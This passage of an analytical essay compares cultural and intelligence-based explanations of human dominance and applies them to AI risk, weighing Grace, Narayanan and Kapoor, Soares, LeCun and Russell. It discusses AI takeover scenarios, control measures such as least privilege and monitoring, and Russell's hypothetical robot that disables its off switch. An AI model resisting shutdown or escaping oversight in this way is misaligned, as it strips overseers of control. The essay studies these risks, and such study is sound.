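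Change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where e is about 2.718, and declines if N is smaller. If α/β is 7, a population needs about 616 learners to keep improving. If α/β is 8, as it might be for a skill that is harder to copy, it needs about 1,674. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

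| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 500 | −0.21 | −1.21 |

The same population can therefore get better at one craft while it loses another. Variation among learners helps, because a wider range of results makes it more likely that somebody will surpass the best net-maker. Adding learners also helps, but each extra learner helps less than the last, since each doubling of N adds only about 0.69β per generation.

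### Tasmania and the dispute over population size

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land they had crossed and left their descendants about 200 km from the mainland. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

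Tasmanians had once made at least some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site on the island, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but by 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Warm clothing may have disappeared with them, because people probably used some of the bone tools to make it. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer.

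Henrich starts with an estimate that Tasmania had 4,000 inhabitants at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people. Before the sea rose, the islanders had been part of a much larger network. In the table, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the harder skill goes from improving to declining, while the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly. This fits with Tasmanians losing bone tools while their stone tools became finer. Henrich assumes in the model that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else.

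Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived on similar foods in an even colder coastal climate. These foragers used nets, harpoons and bark canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process with seven tools. It is therefore hard to believe that climate made all such tools useless in Tasmania. The evidence about fishing is weaker. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has argued that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich accepts that Tasmanians may never have fished and says his argument does not depend on whether they did.

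Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person in the population. In simulations, population size made no difference to skill when children copied only a parent or when everyone copied the most common behaviour. They also point out that people who lost their best craftsmen could practise more to make up for it, or accept slightly worse results. If disease strikes a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, the survivors may catch only 90, but they have fewer people to feed and no obvious reason to abandon nets.

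Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If a proportion p of learners copies the best person and the rest copy their parents, the change in skill is p times the result of the original formula. Skill then changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed for improvement stays the same unless p is zero. This is a good answer to the claim that the model works only if everyone copies the best person. However, the formula implies that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, while those who copy an expert do. If children also lose some skill when they copy their parents, a population needs more learners than the original formula suggests.

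The two sides also disagree about the evidence from real societies. Vaesen and colleagues say that recorded societies and archaeological finds do not show the predicted link between population size and cultural complexity. Henrich and colleagues answer that the critics relied on census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which can be much larger than a group's own population if it often meets its neighbours. They also cite laboratory experiments in which group size and connections between people affected how much skill built up. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on prehistoric societies, because nobody can now count their contacts. The experiments are better evidence for the basic mechanism than Tasmania is, and Henrich and colleagues themselves say that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian case.

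### The long period before farming

The timing of human expansion is another way to compare the two explanations. If intelligence alone brought power, humans should have become powerful soon after modern human brains appeared, whereas if power depended on accumulated knowledge, there should have been a long, slow start. Most of the 300,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* had passed before the great expansion out of Africa, which Boyd and colleagues date to between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by about 13,000. Farming came later, so it cannot explain this expansion or the early extinctions of large animals.

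The earlier technology fits the idea of slow accumulation. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe kits from about 100,000 years ago for processing ochre, a natural pigment. The kits combined techniques from very different times. People controlled fire at least 780,000 years ago and worked with pigments at least 315,000 years ago, while the earliest evidence of shellfish gathering is about 164,000 years old. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, note that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of species without cultural learning. The advantage of culture was that it produced useful tools much faster than genetic evolution could.

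Brain size gives some support to the cultural explanation. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reviews fossil data in which brain volume began to increase about two million years ago and roughly doubled between early *Homo* and late *Homo sapiens*. Yet the number of steps in making stone tools hardly changed until about 600,000 years ago, although some other measures of stone technology did improve early on. Volume is only a rough guide to intelligence, but it has declined since the end of the last ice age. Brain growth therefore cannot explain the increase in human power over the past 12,000 years, when people invented farming, cities and science.

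Those who credit intelligence can reply that brains may have changed in ways that skulls do not reveal, most obviously in their capacity for language. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d’Errico (2025) assessed what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on 103 cultural traits from the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age. They concluded that people could explain things to one another at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with both gestures and words, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial to the emergence of modern language. If the ability to use modern language evolved that late, the delay before the great expansion was shorter than the age of the species suggests. The dates are uncertain because they depend on judgements about how hard ancient skills were to learn, and the researchers acknowledge that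 modern archaeologists did not grow up practising those skills.

Boyd and colleagues note that Neanderthals and other earlier humans never spread beyond Africa and the temperate parts of southern Eurasia, while *Homo sapiens* reached the Arctic. Neanderthals may have been worse at planning or speaking, or just as capable but with fewer people to learn from. Migliano and Vinicius attribute the success of *Homo sapiens* largely to its social networks. DNA from hunter-gatherers who lived in Europe about 34,000 years ago shows little inbreeding, which suggests that people often moved between groups. This evidence does not show that Neanderthals had equally capable minds, though a lack of art or ornaments would not prove them less capable, because some modern African foragers also leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour, as Colagè and d'Errico point out.

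The early extinctions of large animals do not settle the matter either. The hunters who first entered Australia or the Americas had weapons and knowledge developed over many generations, but they also had to work out how to hunt animals their ancestors had never seen.

### Culture in other animals

If cumulative culture explains human dominance, it should be absent or much more limited in other animals. Many species have traditions, but a tradition that never improves is not cumulative. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, list four requirements: an animal changes its behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves their performance, and the process repeats with further improvements.

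Homing pigeons can meet all four. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, a pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five "generations". By the end, these pigeons flew shorter routes than single birds or unchanging pairs that had repeated the same journey. But in a different experiment, where chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys had to solve a three-stage puzzle to get increasingly desirable food, they failed to build on what they had learned to reach the higher stages.

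Cumulative improvement also occurs in other animals, and it does not seem to require an especially clever species. Mesoudi and Thornton find that human culture differs most clearly in being open-ended. In every animal experiment they reviewed, only a single behaviour could improve, and only up to a fixed limit. A pigeon's route, for example, can become no shorter than a straight line. People can combine skills from separate traditions and find new uses for old inventions, as when shipbuilders used the iron hinges of cathedral and castle doors for rudders. One invention can also create a need for others, as the car did for better rubber tyres.

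Migliano and Vinicius think social life limits chimpanzee culture more than a lack of ability does. Young chimpanzees can imitate, and some in the wild use stones as dolls, copying how adults care for infants. But dominant chimpanzees rarely let others get close enough to watch a difficult skill, so the young learn such skills mostly from their mothers. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. If these figures stand in for N in Henrich's formula, the difference adds about 2.7β per generation.

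This explanation suggests that humans and chimpanzees differ less in mental ability than in achievement. It still leaves a mental gap, because maintaining friendly relations with hundreds of people may itself require unusual abilities. Hunter-gatherers remember distant friends, exchange gifts with them and cooperate with people who are not relatives. Intelligence may therefore have helped create the social networks that cultural explanations rely on.

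### Inventors and learners

People cannot accumulate inventions unless somebody invents things. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the kayak keel in West Greenland. When guns arrived, Inuit hunters found that a kayak drifted off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work. He then fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to keep the kayak steady. Over the next 50 years, small changes produced the modern keel.

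Deliberate experiment, imitation and luck all contributed to the keel. Reimer understood the problem and borrowed an idea from another tradition, a case of combinational creativity. But his design worked badly, and others improved it by accident, though they still had to notice that the accident was useful. Richerson and Boyd argue more generally that individual learning matters most when a good idea is new and rare, because few people have a chance to copy it. Once more people have adopted it, others can compare the results and choose the best version. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out that population size also matters, since large populations have more inventors.

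Ability also affects how well people learn. In Henrich's formula, better learners have a lower α because they lose less when they copy. If this reduces α/β from 8 to 7, the number of learners needed for a skill to keep improving falls from 1,674 to 616. A modest improvement in learning can therefore do as much as nearly tripling the population. Very poor learners, with an α/β of 15, would need a population of about 1.8 million. Cultural improvement therefore depends on both how well people copy and how many others they can copy from.

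Culture may in turn have allowed humans to evolve greater intelligence. Richerson and Boyd point out that large brains need a lot of energy and that large-brained children depend on adults for a long time. Without help, a species whose brain grew too large would reproduce so slowly that it risked extinction. Cooking, tools and shared childcare allowed humans to raise such children and still have babies more often than chimpanzees do. Larger brains could then support more learning and invention, which made it possible to feed even larger brains.

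On this view, intelligence and culture multiply each other, so human power cannot be divided into separate shares for each. Franklin's men were intelligent but lacked the local knowledge they needed, while chimpanzees can watch a human use a tool for years without starting a tradition of improving it. The case for culture is strongest in explaining why human power grew so much after the brain stopped growing. It is weaker in explaining why only one species began to accumulate knowledge without apparent limit, because that ability probably depended on how well its members could learn, communicate and invent.

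## Does the explanation of human dominance apply to machines?

If human power came from individual intelligence, a single machine clearly more intelligent than any person might be able to take that power away. It could predict its opponents' actions and invent methods they had no defence against, as Pinker's hunters did with the armadillo. If human power came from accumulated culture, intelligence alone would give the machine little power. It would also need access to the knowledge people have built up, a way to add to it, and a position in society from which to use it. An engineer with a brilliant design for a bridge still needs land, money, builders and permission.

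People who credit intelligence for human dominance therefore worry mainly about how capable the best single system is, while those who credit culture also have to ask how many systems there are, how well they share what they learn, and what humans allow them to do.

### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) applies the cultural explanation to machines by comparing Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power probably came from intelligence, but hardly any of that intelligence was his own. It belonged to Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks, instant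 messaging and the internet, whereas Alice's people might occasionally hold a meeting of several tribes to trade.

So a machine exactly as intelligent as a person, but without access to anyone else's knowledge, should do about as well as Alice. With full access, a machine twice as intelligent as any human would get a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, but its technology would not be twice as good, because a single individual adds almost nothing to the total.

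Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the legendary mathematician John von Neumann among them. Someone who expects a slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons than humanity has is wrongly comparing it with one person instead of a hundred thousand.

Counting people can mislead, though, and Grace herself gives the exception. If several people can solve mathematical problems at difficulty level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve one either. A machine slightly better than the best person could therefore surpass all of humanity at these problems. Building an atomic bomb was very different, because much of the work was construction and producing uranium and plutonium. Research that depends on one key idea may be closer to the level 10 problem.

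Grace also doubts that intelligence gives individuals much power over others in the same society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but does not put them in charge. Yudkowsky had argued in reply to Chollet that humans are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace responds that in chess, at least, the range of human skill is wide compared with the gap between amateurs and random play. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Computers also took about four decades to get from amateur play in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997. However, the figures for random play are guesses from an online forum,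 and people may differ much more in a skill they have practised than in general ability.

### Reading, copying and sharing

Grace concedes that her objection may make little difference to the outcome. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at coordinating and at extracting information from humanity's stockpile of knowledge. If so, the cultural explanation makes machines look more dangerous than the individual one does.

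Some knowledge will be harder for machines to get. People pick up habits by living with others, and a factory's owner profits from its builders' ideas without being able to explain those ideas. The Polar Inuit, for example, remembered that kayaks existed but could not make one. Grace expects machines to learn such things too if people give them the same opportunities humans have.

Machines also have advantages that no human society has had. An apprentice takes years to learn a trade and learns it imperfectly, whereas a trained neural network is a set of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. In Henrich's model, exact copying would prevent skill from being lost between teacher and learner, but it would also remove the lucky variations, so the copies would still have to experiment. If one copy discovers something useful, its developers can pass a record of the discovery to all the others.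 Developers can also run many copies at once, and these may work faster than people.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* builds on these advantages to argue that AI would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity. Systems only as capable as people might quickly rival human civilisation in population and resources. The essay compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Ten thousand copies that each matched a Manhattan Project worker and worked ten times as fast would replace Grace's hundred thousand people, at least for the thinking part of the work.

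Construction, transport and waiting for experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and machines do it k times as fast, the project takes (1 − s) + s/k of its original time. When s is one half and k is 1,000, that is just over 50%. Similarly, a clever person who thought a thousand times faster than normal could fit 30,000 years of thought into 30 years, yet might still fail to recreate modern technology in the Stone Age, because digging ore and building furnaces take time. In a modern city, the same person could pay others to do the digging.

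Soares replied briefly to Grace on Twitter, citing ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, as evidence that there are "superpowers" limited only by thinking. Ribosomes show how much can be done with molecules, but they are weaker evidence that thought alone could achieve as much, because evolution produced them by trial and error over a very long time.

Soares also answered Grace's comparison with corporations. She had argued that the usual case for AI catastrophe would apply to them too, since they pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, yet people keep them more or less under control. Soares replied that humans cannot be combined into a superintelligent corporation. If he is right, the control of corporations gives little reason to think people could control machines, which may combine their abilities much better than employees do.

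When humans spread around the world, other animals had very little shared knowledge to use against them. The first machines with human-level abilities, however, will meet people who already have science, armies and AI tools of their own. Grace notes that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 with an image generator. A reader commenting on Grace's list objects that once AI is better than people, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI. The human partner helps only while the human can do something better than the AI, or something that other people trust only a human to do.

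The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's secret weapon*, gives a more hopeful reason to apply the cultural explanation to machines. Groups reason better when their members differ, so he argues that even AIs more intelligent than us would have a reason to value human flourishing. Exact copies of an AI are likely to share the same blind spots, which supports his argument. But developers could also get variety by training different models, and humans could be useful to AIs without having any power. Plant breeders, for example, value the wild relatives of crops for their genetic variety, but the plants have no control over what happens to them.

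### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think the word "intelligence" hides the main question. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of working with and controlling AI.

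The blogger dkalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who expect superintelligence tend to assume more capable models will also be more powerful, so they concentrate on not losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think that institutions and regulations can prevent capability from turning into power. Their methods include auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that can design a poison but cannot order chemicals, pay anyone or run a laboratory has a dangerous capability but little power to use it.

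They also doubt that capability can rise without limit. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes tasks by what limits human performance. Computation limits people at chess, so machines can far outperform them. Medical research is often limited by missing knowledge, and a faster thinker still has to wait for trial results. He thinks that writing has intrinsic limits and that most tasks are not like chess. Grace agrees that some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, leave little room for improvement, but she guesses that there is a lot of room overall.

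Narayanan uses radiology to illustrate the gap between capability and practical effect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan reports that the profession is instead projected to grow for decades, and apparently not because anyone has identified a capability in which radiologists outperform AI.

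The main weakness of this position is that people may hand power over to machines. dkalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to overcome many of the obstacles to using AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that people worldwide already copy large chunks of AI output and run them unsupervised on their own computers. The reviewer doubts anyone would follow even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence. Least privilege works only as long as the people in charge think the safety is worth the lost time and money.

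In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the same distinction using politics. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people collaborate. He notes that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

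One of Patel's readers accepts this picture but finds it no more reassuring, because a single AI is already a collective if it can copy itself and transfer its memories. Whether such a collective gains power depends partly on who gets paid. Grace expects that AI systems mostly won't receive wages and that their owners will sell their work, so the results will add to the technology everyone shares. An AI that writes advertisements might slip in material that serves its own goals, but it would gain influence slowly. Her argument depends on people continuing to own the systems and collect the proceeds, and they could gradually give that up through a series of separate decisions.

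### Large models as cultural technologies

Some researchers object to treating today's AI as a rival to humans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models, meaning LLMs and similar systems for images and sound, with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that these models let people use information that other people have accumulated.

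They compare a model's output with a market price. A buyer does not need to know how a producer makes a product, because the price compresses much information into one usable number and discards the rest. A large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application in effect draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) describes LLMs as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

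On this view, the comparison with gorillas wrongly treats AI as a rival to humans. A large model is instead a tool, like the libraries and markets that helped make humans dominant. It could still do great harm. Farrell and colleagues note that advances in print were important in the French Revolution, and that central banks overlooked the housing market before the crash of 2008 because they reduced the economy to a few variables. They worry that the few owners of large models might take the benefits at everyone else's expense, which would shift power between people rather than from people to machines.

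Farrell and colleagues also repeated a point from the debate about human evolution, that imitation would be useless if nobody innovated. They wrote in 2025 that artificial systems were still very far from exploring a changing world, revising their beliefs and setting new goals as people can, but saw no reason in principle why a future system could not.

The argument is persuasive about where a model's knowledge comes from, but less so about what a model can do. Training on tasks with checkable answers can reward solutions that no person wrote. AI systems can also carry out tasks, which a library cannot. The Argument describes AI agents that run vending machines and social media accounts, though not well, and the reviewer had an AI modify a computer game, which it did correctly on the first attempt. If Boyd and colleagues are right, people also owe most of their abilities to what others have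 taught them. Since humans are still agents, a system that consists largely of other people's knowledge can evidently be one too.

### Humans design AI

Humans design AI, which gives them a kind of control that apes never had over humans. People choose what a model learns from, test it before release and can decline to run it. If gorillas had been able to breed early humans for obedience, the relationship between the two species might be different today.

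Developers design a network's training, but they do not write its goals into it directly. They adjust the network until its behaviour looks right on the examples they have. The Argument's reviewer notes that every AI company tries to shape how its models behave and that the attempts often go badly wrong, as when a Microsoft chatbot threatened a New York Times reporter. But the reviewer adds that models answer easy questions such as 2 + 2 correctly every time, and is uncertain whether developers could make a much more capable system safe.

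Grace is more optimistic about learning from examples. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace answers that a face without a nose does not look human either, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Perhaps AI can learn values equally well. The usual reply is that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a skilled fraudster does with his victims. So the success of image generators makes it more likely that machines will understand human values, but does not show whether they will act on them.

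### Conflict without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, thinks the comparison confuses intelligence with the desire to dominate. In a post on Twitter, he argued that this desire comes from living in social hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, whereas orangutans, which are clever but not very social, do not. Among humans, the cleverest people do not rule everyone else, and many politicians have staff who are more intelligent than they are but do not want to replace them. LeCun expects people to build AI that resembles such staff.

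Russell argues that a machine could act against us without any desire to dominate if its goals conflict with ours. His example in *Human Compatible* is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The robot succeeds 95% of the time if it leaves the switch alone, and always succeeds if it can disable the switch without hindering its task. A robot that simply maximises its chance of fetching the coffee will therefore disable the switch, without any fear of death or love of power. Similarly, people who clear a forest for timber can harm the gorillas living there without wanting to dominate them.

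The example shows that LeCun's distinction is not enough to make a machine safe, but not that most machines would behave like the robot, which values only coffee and loses nothing by disabling the switch. Grace points out that taking over the world would help with almost any human goal, including finding romance, but hardly anyone considers it because it is so difficult. A machine might find it easier, but the argument works only if taking over is easy enough to be a better option than every ordinary way of reaching the goal. Many systems may also have only short-term goals. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to accumulate money for better training.

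LeCun has to explain how developers would reliably produce a brilliant assistant with no goals that conflict with those of its employer. Some human dictators began as trusted subordinates. The Argument's reviewer accepts that a machine with long-term goals and a large enough advantage in planning would win, and compares human plans to contain it with five-year-olds plotting to steal biscuits from their parents. But much of the disagreement about motives depends on whether anyone can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and the reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for their claim that nobody can.

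### AI's share of AI research

Under the cultural explanation, it also matters whether machines can add to the stock of knowledge as well as draw on it. AI research is a useful case to examine because progress there could make the machines better at research. The Argument's reviewer writes that AI already does original research in limited contexts. Grace points out that such a feedback loop need not be fast. Technology already helps people improve technology, so a confident prediction of disaster needs evidence that AI would sharply speed up the process.

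The formula for project time shows why AI could do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill a quarter of researchers' working time, the remaining work would still take 75% of the original time, so research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to take over at least half the work to double the speed, and at least 90% to make research ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out the extra experiments that cheap labour might allow and the time people would spend checking the AI's work. It also assumes that all tasks are equally easy to hand over, but the last ones left to people may be the hardest, such as deciding which problems are worth working on.

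## The case that machines can exceed human creativity

Choosing a problem worth working on is itself a creative task, so how much research machines can take over depends partly on how creative they can become. The main argument that they could surpass people concerns what creativity is made of, so it does not depend on how good today's models are. It has five steps:

1. Creativity comes from ordinary mental abilities, such as memory, perception and conceptual thinking.
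2. The human brain is a physical system that has these abilities.
3. A machine, which is also a physical system, could have them too.
4. No known law of nature makes the human level the highest possible.
5. So machines could become more creative than people.

The first two steps follow Boden, who adds self-criticism to the list of abilities and writes that the human brain "doesn't do it by magic". A songwriter, for example, remembers other songs, hears that a line is weak and tries another word. This requires no special creative faculty, though doing it well may take years of practice.

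People disagree more about the third step. The blog post *What is Creativity?*, by a researcher who also paints, compares AI to a helicopter, which can hover like a hummingbird but is a poor model of how one works. The blogger thinks AI similarly reproduces some results of human thought by almost entirely different means, and that good output alone doesn't make a machine creative in the human sense. That matters less to the question of power, because a machine could exceed humans without working the way they do, just as a helicopter can carry far more than a bird.

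The fourth step matters most, because without it the argument shows only that machines could equal people. Bostrom's figures on the speed and size of computers support this step, and so does the range of human ability. Some people are far more creative than others, so the average level is not the maximum. Even the most creative people so far are unlikely to have reached the maximum, because evolution favoured survival and reproduction rather than the ability to produce symphonies or proofs.

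Still, this step relies on the absence of any known obstacle, and someone may yet find one. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, believes he has found one. According to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, he argues that LLMs cannot be more creative than an average person "under current design principles". Even if he is right, that would not rule out machines built in other ways.

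### Variation and selection

The argument does not explain how a machine would come up with good new ideas. One answer comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thought works like evolution. People produce many variations on an idea, keep the few that work and vary those again. He called the variation "blind", meaning that people cannot tell in advance which attempts will succeed, though the attempts need not be random. A composer trying out endings uses what she knows about harmony, but she still has to hear each one to know whether it works.

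Another psychologist, Dean Keith Simonton, developed the theory and looked for evidence in the careers of artists and scientists. He found that a person's number of important works rises roughly in line with their total number of works, so the people with the most successes tend to have the most failures. If they could tell in advance which ideas would work, they would presumably waste less effort. Critics reply that experts do not search blindly, since a good chemist ignores most possible compounds. Simonton later treated blindness as a matter of degree.

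A computer can carry out the same process. A generator produces candidates, and a verifier, which is any procedure that reliably tells good candidates from bad ones, keeps the good ones. For example, an LLM can write 500 versions of a program, and automatic tests can show which versions work and which of those is fastest. AlphaEvolve improves programs in roughly this way. Developers also use verifiers to train LLMs on tasks with checkable results.

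Boden describes earlier programs that evolved coloured images by making random changes to their own rules. In each generation, a person picked the most attractive images, and the program bred the next generation from them. Some images looked so unlike their parents that viewers could see no connection. Boden remarks that it was relatively easy to make a program transform its rules but hard to state people's aesthetic values clearly.

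### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine finding a surprising idea comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players usually chose the third or fourth. Some professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one, and Lee later called the move creative.

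AlphaGo's design explains how it found move 37. One neural network, first trained on games between strong human players, suggested likely moves. Another, trained on games AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated who was winning. A search program then tried sequences of moves and used both networks to compare them. DeepMind's researchers said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it, but AlphaGo did because its search showed that the move was likely to help it win.

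This was exploratory creativity in Boden's classification, because AlphaGo broke a habit of strong players but kept the rules of the game. People could still find unexpected moves too, and Lee won the fourth game with one that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely. But a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In 2017 DeepMind reported that it had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to none, so human examples evidently did not limit how well a program could play.

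*What is Creativity?* objects that people quote Lee's remark too freely, because winning at Go is a fixed goal, while artists and researchers often change their goals as they work. The rules of Go also determine exactly who has won, so a program can learn from millions of games without needing people to judge the results.

### The best of many attempts

AlphaGo could consider far more moves than Lee, and machines can generally make many more attempts than people. To see how much this helps, suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The table shows how far above average the best idea should be, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and only about 2% of ideas are more than two standard deviations above average.)

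| Number of ideas | Best idea, if independent | Best idea, if correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 |

A machine could therefore beat a person without having better ideas on average. Suppose its ideas are on average one standard deviation worse than a specialist's but vary just as much. The best of 1,000 independent ideas from the machine would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the specialist's average, while the best of ten from the specialist would be about 1.5 above it. A whole profession is harder to beat, because its members also produce thousands of ideas and differ in training and experience.

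The last column matters because a model's outputs often resemble one another. If the quality of ideas in a batch correlates at 0.75, the quality of each idea is √0.75 × S + √0.25 × I, where S is shared by the whole batch, I is specific to that idea, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best idea improves only the individual part, which has a weight of √0.25, or 0.5, so the gain is half what it would be with independent ideas. The best of a thousand such ideas is on average about as good as the best of twelve independent ones.

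All of the gain disappears if nobody can recognise the best idea, because a random pick from 1,000 ideas is, on average, no better than a single idea. Most judges fall between random picking and perfect recognition. If a judge's ratings correlate with true quality at 0.5, the gain from independent ideas is again half the figure in the table. Judging also takes time. A person who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 ideas needs 83 hours, while an automatic test that takes one second per idea finishes in 17 minutes.

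Building on the best idea usually works better than starting again each time. A batch of 100 independent ideas gains about 2.5. Ten rounds of ten ideas, each round varying the best idea from the one before, would gain about 1.5 per round, or 15 in total. This assumes that the variations stay equally useful, but in practice the gains shrink because a good idea is harder to improve than a poor one. Henrich's net-makers improved in a similar way, with each generation copying the best of the last.

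Nobody knows whether the quality of real ideas follows a bell curve. If a few are enormously better than the rest, as with best-selling books, making many attempts matters even more than the table suggests.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model that learns by imitation can do better than the people it imitates. They trained small versions of the kind of neural network behind LLMs on human games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict what came next. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

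Zhang and colleagues then set the temperature to 0.001, so that each model nearly always produced the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about a 1,500 rating.

They could do this because different players make different mistakes. Suppose that in one position players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities also plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. In effect, a low temperature makes the model take a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that reproduces the probabilities exactly cannot beat the best player it learned from, so the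 low temperature is essential.

They also compared the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 with those of Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, but the gains were much larger in a few positions, probably the ones where a weak player might blunder.

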